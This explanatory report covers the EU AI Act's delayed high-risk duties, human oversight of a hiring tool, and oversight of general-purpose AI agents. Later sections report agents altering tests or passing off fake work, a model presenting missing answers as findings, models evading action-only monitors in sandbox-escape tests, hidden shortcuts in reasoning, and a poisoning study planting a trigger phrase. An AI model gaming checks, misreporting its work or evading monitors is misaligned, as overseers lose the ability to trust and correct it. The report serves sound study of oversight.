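The amending law is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. Parliament had approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) press release. It moved the main duties for high-risk systems, including Articles 10, 14 and 26, to these dates:

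| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), signed on 8 July, most of the Act does not apply directly to AI in machinery such as industrial robots. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The list of articles that these requirements must reflect includes Articles 10 and 14 but not Article 26, so a factory that uses such a robot may have fewer duties than a hospital that uses diagnostic software.

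The duties will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the new dates. The exemption covers every copy of a design, so a company that sells its first copy in November 2027 can go on selling the same design for years. The exemption gives companies a reason to leave an old design alone, even when a redesign would make it more accurate, as one did for Epic's sepsis model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

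The Omnibus also weakened a duty that was already in force. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge. Article 26 still contains the stricter requirement that overseers of high-risk systems be competent, but that requirement takes effect at the same time as the other postponed duties.

### One hiring tool under the Act

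Suppose a software company sells a tool that scores applicants for call-centre jobs from 0 to 100. The company trained the tool on 50,000 past applications to 20 employers, each labelled by whether a recruiter had invited the applicant to an interview. The tool is high-risk because it evaluates people for jobs. It also profiles them, so it cannot be exempted, even though a recruiter makes every final decision.

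The company has to document where the applications came from and what the label means. An invitation records a recruiter's opinion, not how well somebody would do the job. A better label might be whether a new employee stayed for a year, but that exists only for people who were hired. The company must also look for gaps in the data. If only 3% of the training applications came from people over 55, it has 1,500 examples from that group and should either collect more or warn buyers of the weakness. The instructions have to explain what a score means and how a recruiter can overrule it.

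An employer then buys the tool and receives 1,000 applications. The employer must tell applicants that it is using the tool. If current employees also apply for promotion through it, the employer must inform them and their representatives beforehand. It must also keep the tool's logs and appoint trained recruiters with the authority to reject the tool's ranking. It should monitor changes to its application form as well, because if a new version no longer asks about previous jobs, the tool will receive data that differs from the data it learned from.

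On paper this is a well-supervised system. The following signs would show that the supervision is empty:

- The recruiters see only the 100 applicants with the highest scores, so they can reject someone the tool favoured but can't rescue anyone it rejected.
- They get through the 100 in an hour, or 36 seconds each.
- A manager must approve every departure from the ranking, or judges recruiters by how quickly they fill vacancies.
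- Nobody can name an occasion when a recruiter's objection led to a change in the tool.

The employer could also test the supervision directly by having recruiters judge a random 90 of the 900 unseen applications without the scores. If the recruiters would have interviewed nine of the 90, they are probably missing about 90 suitable people among the 900, although with such a small sample the true number could be from about 50 to 160. This test compares the tool only with the recruiters' opinions. To find discrimination, the employer would have to compare totals for each group, as Amsterdam did. Article 26 requires the employer to monitor the tool but does not specifically require either test.

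### Does the law ask too much of reviewers?

In a 2022 paper, the American researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make flawed systems look legitimate, because an agency can point to the human reviewer when anybody objects, and the reviewer takes the blame when something goes wrong. He wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to show evidence that their form of oversight works, and to submit both to democratic approval. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, describes this as a move from human oversight to "institutional oversight".

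The Act partly addresses Green's criticism. Under the Act, human review can't replace sound data or testing, and the Commission's draft guidelines don't let providers avoid the high-risk class by adding a reviewer. But providers of most Annex III systems, including hiring tools, will assess their own compliance, since the Act currently provides for outside assessors only for biometric systems. Green's central demand was proof, before a system is first used, that oversight catches errors. The Act doesn't require anyone to provide that proof, so his criticism still applies to much of it.

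The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published a similar warning in September 2025. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* examines optimistic assumptions, such as that systems will hand difficult cases to a person and that the person will know what to do and dare to do it. Poland's employment offices used a program from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, many employees working under targets that rewarded volume sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients without a proper review.

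The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight: a person needs the means to intervene, enough information, the freedom to decide and suitable intentions. Articles 14 and 26 cover the first three reasonably well but don't address intentions, which may matter most in hiring. The report cites a study of 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending who worked with either a fair or an unfair AI system. They were no more inclined to follow the fair system's recommendations than the unfair system's, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. A law can't easily regulate intentions, but an employer can stop rewarding speed, and a regulator could ask about speed targets. The report argues that oversight should complement a well-built system rather than make up for a bad one, but it doesn't oppose oversight or the Act.

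### Cost and delay

Companies have objected mainly to the cost and timing. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to pause the main duties for two years. The Omnibus largely accepts the complaint. According to its preamble, compliance has been "heavier than expected", partly because technical standards and national authorities were late. A company can hardly design for "effective" oversight if nobody has worked out how to measure it. This is a fair reason for a delay, but not for weaker duties, because most of the extra cost described in the preamble comes from unfinished preparation. Bad data and empty oversight also do harm, often to patients, suspects or applicants rather than to the company.

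In November 2025, more than 100 organisations, including trade unions, opposed the Omnibus as a retreat from digital rights. The delay lets employers use software to rank applicants or assess staff without the Act's duties on data and oversight for another 16 months, and for longer if the software's design is old. Data protection and discrimination law still apply, but a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination will find it hard to prove without the logs and documents the Act would have required.

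EU governments can act before 2027, because Article 2(11) of the Act lets them keep or introduce rules that are more favourable to workers (the Article is reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A country could require employers to consult staff before introducing a hiring tool, or to test what happens to applicants no recruiter sees. Employers that recruit in several countries would then face different rules in each, which is one of the problems the Act was meant to avoid.

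## General-purpose models: does the argument hold when the system is not narrow?

Under the EU AI Act, a system's purpose largely determines whether it is high-risk. That works for a tool that only scores job applicants, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose. It can score applicants, write software and plan a bathroom. Companies increasingly run these models as agents, which carry out a task in many steps and use tools such as a web browser or an email account without asking permission each time.

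The argument's first premise, that today's AI systems are narrow, is false for general-purpose models. Its conclusions about oversight, data and ethical rules could still be true of these models, but would need different support.

### How broad the leading models are

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance work that clients paid for. It contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, from 358 freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The work includes architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what the professional delivered. The score is the share of projects in which the evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good.

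The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 41.3% in November, or about 99 of the 240 projects, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8% (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*). The leading agent still falls short of the professional on most projects, but no narrow system could attempt most of them.

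METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures how long a task a model can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs the model several times on each task and fits a curve of this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^b]

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the time horizon measures a task's difficulty for people, not how long the AI can work alone.

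Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the best public models have a horizon of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If b were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete 90% of three-hour tasks and 25% of 81-hour tasks.

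The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tenfold increases also differ in difficulty, with the move from three-minute to 30-minute tasks much easier for AI than the move from 30 minutes to five hours.

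A horizon measured on tidy software tasks is also a poor guide to other work. On the Remote Labor Index, success didn't fall as projects took people longer. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with internal figures reported by OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Results are uneven even within one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

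In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each task had a list of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee, and the best models met 65% of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those outputs if a person had submitted it.

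In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The models' failure on every task is a little less damning than it sounds, because Epoch had already removed one task, making basic charts, after Fable 5.1 learned to do it acceptably on the first attempt most of the time.

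### Mistakes that a broad model still doesn't notice

General-purpose models handle unfamiliar cases better than the program that had to call a human face a cat or a dog, because they can answer "neither" or ask what the user wants. But they still overlook signs that something has gone wrong. In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models.

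The Center for AI Safety ran into a related problem when it built an AI judge to do the work of the index's human evaluators. Its staff tuned the judge on four older models until its overall pass rate matched the human one, 3.3%. They then tried it on two models it had not seen before:

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

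This is distribution shift in a system that is not narrow. The newer models' work differed from the work used for tuning, and the judge passed much of it that people rejected. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help track progress, but a client who relied on it to accept finished work would pay for many bad projects.

METR found a similar weakness in judgement in its November tests. Its staff asked models to design new evaluations of AI and considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task has an answer key, so developers have little to train models against.

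### From ignorance to conduct

One of GPT-5.5's failures on the Remote Labor Index was different. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The model produced a crude, misshapen block as its 3D design, but delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator. Someone who looked only at the picture would have thought the job was done, so an evaluator had to open the 3D file to discover the substitution.

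A sepsis model trained on bad labels gives poor scores, but it produces nothing to make them look better. An agent can make poor results look successful, because it has many ways to pursue a goal and training may have rewarded those that only appeared to succeed. Developers call this cheating or reward hacking. In a typical case, an agent asked to repair a program instead alters the test so that the broken program passes.

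Gray Swan, a security company, began to publish cheating rates in December 2026 in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. They cover 25 scenarios:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Greater ability doesn't explain the higher cheating rates, since the two strongest models cheated least. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon both come from Google, yet their cheating rates differ by a factor of almost eight. How a developer trains a model evidently matters a great deal. However, twenty-five scenarios can't show how often the same agents would cheat in an ordinary office, and a user can't guess the rate from the quality of a model's work.

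Cheating is harder to police when it is rare. Imagine a monitor that catches 90% of cheating and wrongly flags 1% of honest runs. More than 99% of the monitor's flags would be correct for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only about 42% would be for GPT-6.2 Astra. Screening for a rare disease produces many false alarms for the same reason. More than half the runs that staff investigated for the best-behaved agent would be honest, and the staff might stop looking carefully.

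Human review also catches fewer errors when some failures look like successes. A reviewer who normally catches half of a machine's errors would catch 25 of the 50 it makes in 1,000 cases. If 20 of the 50 look like successes and the reviewer catches only one in ten of those, the total falls to 17. An organisation that tested this reviewer with planted errors would overestimate the share caught unless it disguised the planted errors equally well.

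Whether or not a model has intentions in the human sense, the people who supervise it need to know whether its failures happen at random or tend to occur where a check won't find them. Better knowledge of the subject doesn't remove the second kind of failure, and may make it harder to spot. So even if a general-purpose model no longer needs oversight because of ignorance outside its domain, it could still need oversight because of how it behaves.

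### Stopping a release, and seeing less of the reasoning

OpenAI exercised such supervision in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November and has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table.

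This was system-level monitoring before release, and it was a success for human oversight. That success depended on tests that revealed the behaviour and on a company being willing to give up a launch.

Such tests may be getting harder to design. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search this text for signs of deception or cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when researchers ask them to. In other tests, researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), and recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

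The researchers had instructed the models to escape, so the results concern ability and don't show that the models would try this unprompted. The results still matter because developers have relied on a window that is closing, and the institute says other methods can't yet fully replace it. Human oversight of general-purpose models is therefore becoming both more necessary and less dependable because the models can do more.

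### Setting limits before an agent starts

Agents also make it harder to choose between checking each output and monitoring the whole system. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles a research leader's email, with dozens of items an hour. The agent saves her little work if she has to approve every reply, but if she checks only overall patterns, she may learn too late that it has told a journalist about unpublished results.

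Baum and colleagues propose that she do much of her oversight in advance. Before the agent starts, she sets rules, constraints, values and the conditions under which it must stop and ask her. Afterwards she inspects its logs and the reasons it gave for its choices, then revises her instructions. They intend this to supplement live intervention, since the stopping conditions determine when a person steps in.

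The proposal is sensible, and remote assistance for driverless taxis already works partly this way. But one event can trigger the stopping condition for many agents at once, a weakness that San Francisco's power cut exposed. The proposal also relies on the agent to recognise the condition and to explain its reasons accurately afterwards. If visible reasoning becomes a poorer guide to what a model is doing, people who inspect it will correct fewer mistakes.

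The EU's AI Act doesn't mention agents by name, but a recruitment agent that ranks applicants is high-risk like any other hiring tool. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. They advise providers to start by listing every external action the agent can take, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. This is a better starting point than the agent's purpose, which may change with each instruction.

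### What broad training data cure, and what they bring

Training on broad data fixes some of the faults of narrow systems. A general-purpose model has learned from a wide variety of pictures and text, so fewer cases are as new to it as walnut floorboards were to the cleaning machine. Users can also correct some mismatches in plain words. A hospital could tell such a model which definition of sepsis to apply, whereas a narrow model would need new labels and new training, but the hospital would still have to choose the definition.

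Nobody can read this much data, and some of it comes from websites that anyone can edit. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested how much harm a small amount of planted text could do. They trained language models of several sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The training data included documents they had designed to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase.

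The experiment suggests that adding good data doesn't dilute the effect of bad data. About 250 malicious documents were enough for the attack to work at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Those documents made up roughly 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If the attack had required a fixed share of the data, the largest model would have needed more than 5,000 documents, and bigger models would be safer.

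The experiment doesn't establish that so few documents could produce subtler or more dangerous behaviour in a leading model, because gibberish is fairly harmless and 13 billion parameters is small for a language model in 2026. But as with the weather model trained without strong storms, ordinary tests would miss the fault, since the language model behaves normally until the phrase appears.

Faults can also spread from one subject to another. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, by training it further on a small set of 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none.

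In the second and most informative version of the experiment, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a computer security class. A model trained on these examples did not become hostile. The code was equally bad in both versions, so the difference must have come from whether the examples implied that the assistant was deceiving its users or helping them.

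Bad training data harms a narrow system only within its own task. A cleaning machine that has learned from bad labels for spilled juice will ignore juice, but it won't start knocking over lamps. A general-purpose model fine-tuned for one job can also go wrong outside that job, so the company that fine-tunes it has to test its behaviour well beyond the job. Checking only the code that Betley's model wrote would have revealed the security holes but not the model's hostility.

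The third kind of fault lies in the training signal, the score used to rate a model's attempts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes one example. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, even though a 61% fall in openly discussed shortcuts looked like progress.

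The penalty couldn't distinguish a model that took no shortcut from one that took it without saying so, and it rewarded both. A label that records "no visible crumbs" as "clean" has the same fault. For narrow systems, data quality and human oversight can usually be discussed separately, but here the consequence was worse because the bad label made the system harder to supervise. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

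### Written principles and judgement

Amsterdam's ethical framework guided the people who built and ran its welfare model. Developers of general-purpose models also write principles for the model itself. A well-known example is OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave.

Publishing such a document changes nothing until training turns it into behaviour. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024), who worked at OpenAI, explained one way to do this in *Deliberative Alignment*:

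1. A model answers difficult requests with the relevant principles in front of it and writes out how they apply.
2. A second model grades the answers against the principles, and the developers keep the good ones.
3. The developers train the model on those answers with the principles removed from the request, so that it learns to apply them from memory.
4. In further training, a grader that has the principles scores new answers, and the model learns to produce the kind that score well.

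The principles in effect serve as labels, so a vague principle, or a grader that misapplies a clear one, will train the model toward the wrong behaviour, much as careless labelling would. Training on written principles partly avoids Holland Michel's objection to numerical targets for fairness, since the principles stay in words, but the grader still has to reduce each answer to a score.

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026, as described in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The guidance now follows from five values: faithfulness to human intent, which is the foundation, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries set by the company and subject to human oversight. They should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people value. OpenAI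 retired much of its detailed guidance on style. It argues that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, and it is exploring ways to teach them why the principles matter.

One case shows why rules alone are not enough. A user tells an agent to delete every file older than five years to free up space, and one of those files is the only copy of the deeds to her house. A rule to follow instructions would make the agent delete the deeds. A rule never to delete important documents would need a definition of "important", and would stop the agent from helping a user who did want such documents deleted. An agent with reasonable judgement would delete the other files and ask about the deeds. Waymo's conflicting rules about school buses had the same weakness.

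Judgement is harder to check, however. Anyone can tell whether an agent broke a rule against deleting files, but two thoughtful people may disagree about whether it took enough care. Tests can cover only a few of the situations in which the values conflict. Somebody also still has to choose the values and decide which take priority. OpenAI does this for all its users at once, whereas Amsterdam had to justify its definition of fairness for just one welfare office and still could not settle the matter. So the more things a model can do, the more it depends on ethical choices.

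### Who will check the work

As models produce more, human review takes up a larger share of the time a job takes. Imagine a report that takes an employee six hours to write and a colleague two hours to check. If AI writes it ten times as fast, the total falls from 8 hours to 2.6, about three times faster. Even if the writing took no time, the two hours of checking would keep the whole job from being more than four times faster. A company will then want people to check less, or AI to do the checking.

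Some observers expect that pressure to become intense very soon. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz infers that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, could be less than a year away if the trend continues, and he expects that to go badly. Much of METR's report is redacted, so outsiders can't tell how much of the work people still review.

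Some evidence supports AI review. The Center for AI Safety got better results on the Remote Labor Index when a second agent criticised each piece of work and the first revised it. Human reviewers also often miss a machine's errors. But the AI judge that overrated new models by a factor of two to three would have been a dangerous replacement for people, and Epoch found in November that models rated their own output above better human work. An AI reviewer may also miss the same errors as the AI it reviews, just as AI weather models trained on the same reanalysis tended to miss the same records. The Center for AI Safety discovered its judge's error only because people had graded the same projects, which is a good reason to have people check a sample even where AI does most of the reviewing.

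Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a different view of the pace in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will determine the speed of its effects. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. They think institutions have some time to adapt and should use it for reform and for making society more resilient to AI's failures.

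Much of the disagreement is about how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to tasks that require judgement. The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. Models did worst in METR's and Epoch's tests where success was a matter of judgement, which supports the idea of a gap between the two kinds of task. But the leading score on the Remote Labor Index, which consists largely of work that only a person can grade, rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, so the gap can narrow. Even if it closes, organisations may be slow to hand work over. Fable 5.1 could already make an acceptable basic chart most of the time, but Epoch, which studies AI, had only partly automated that task.
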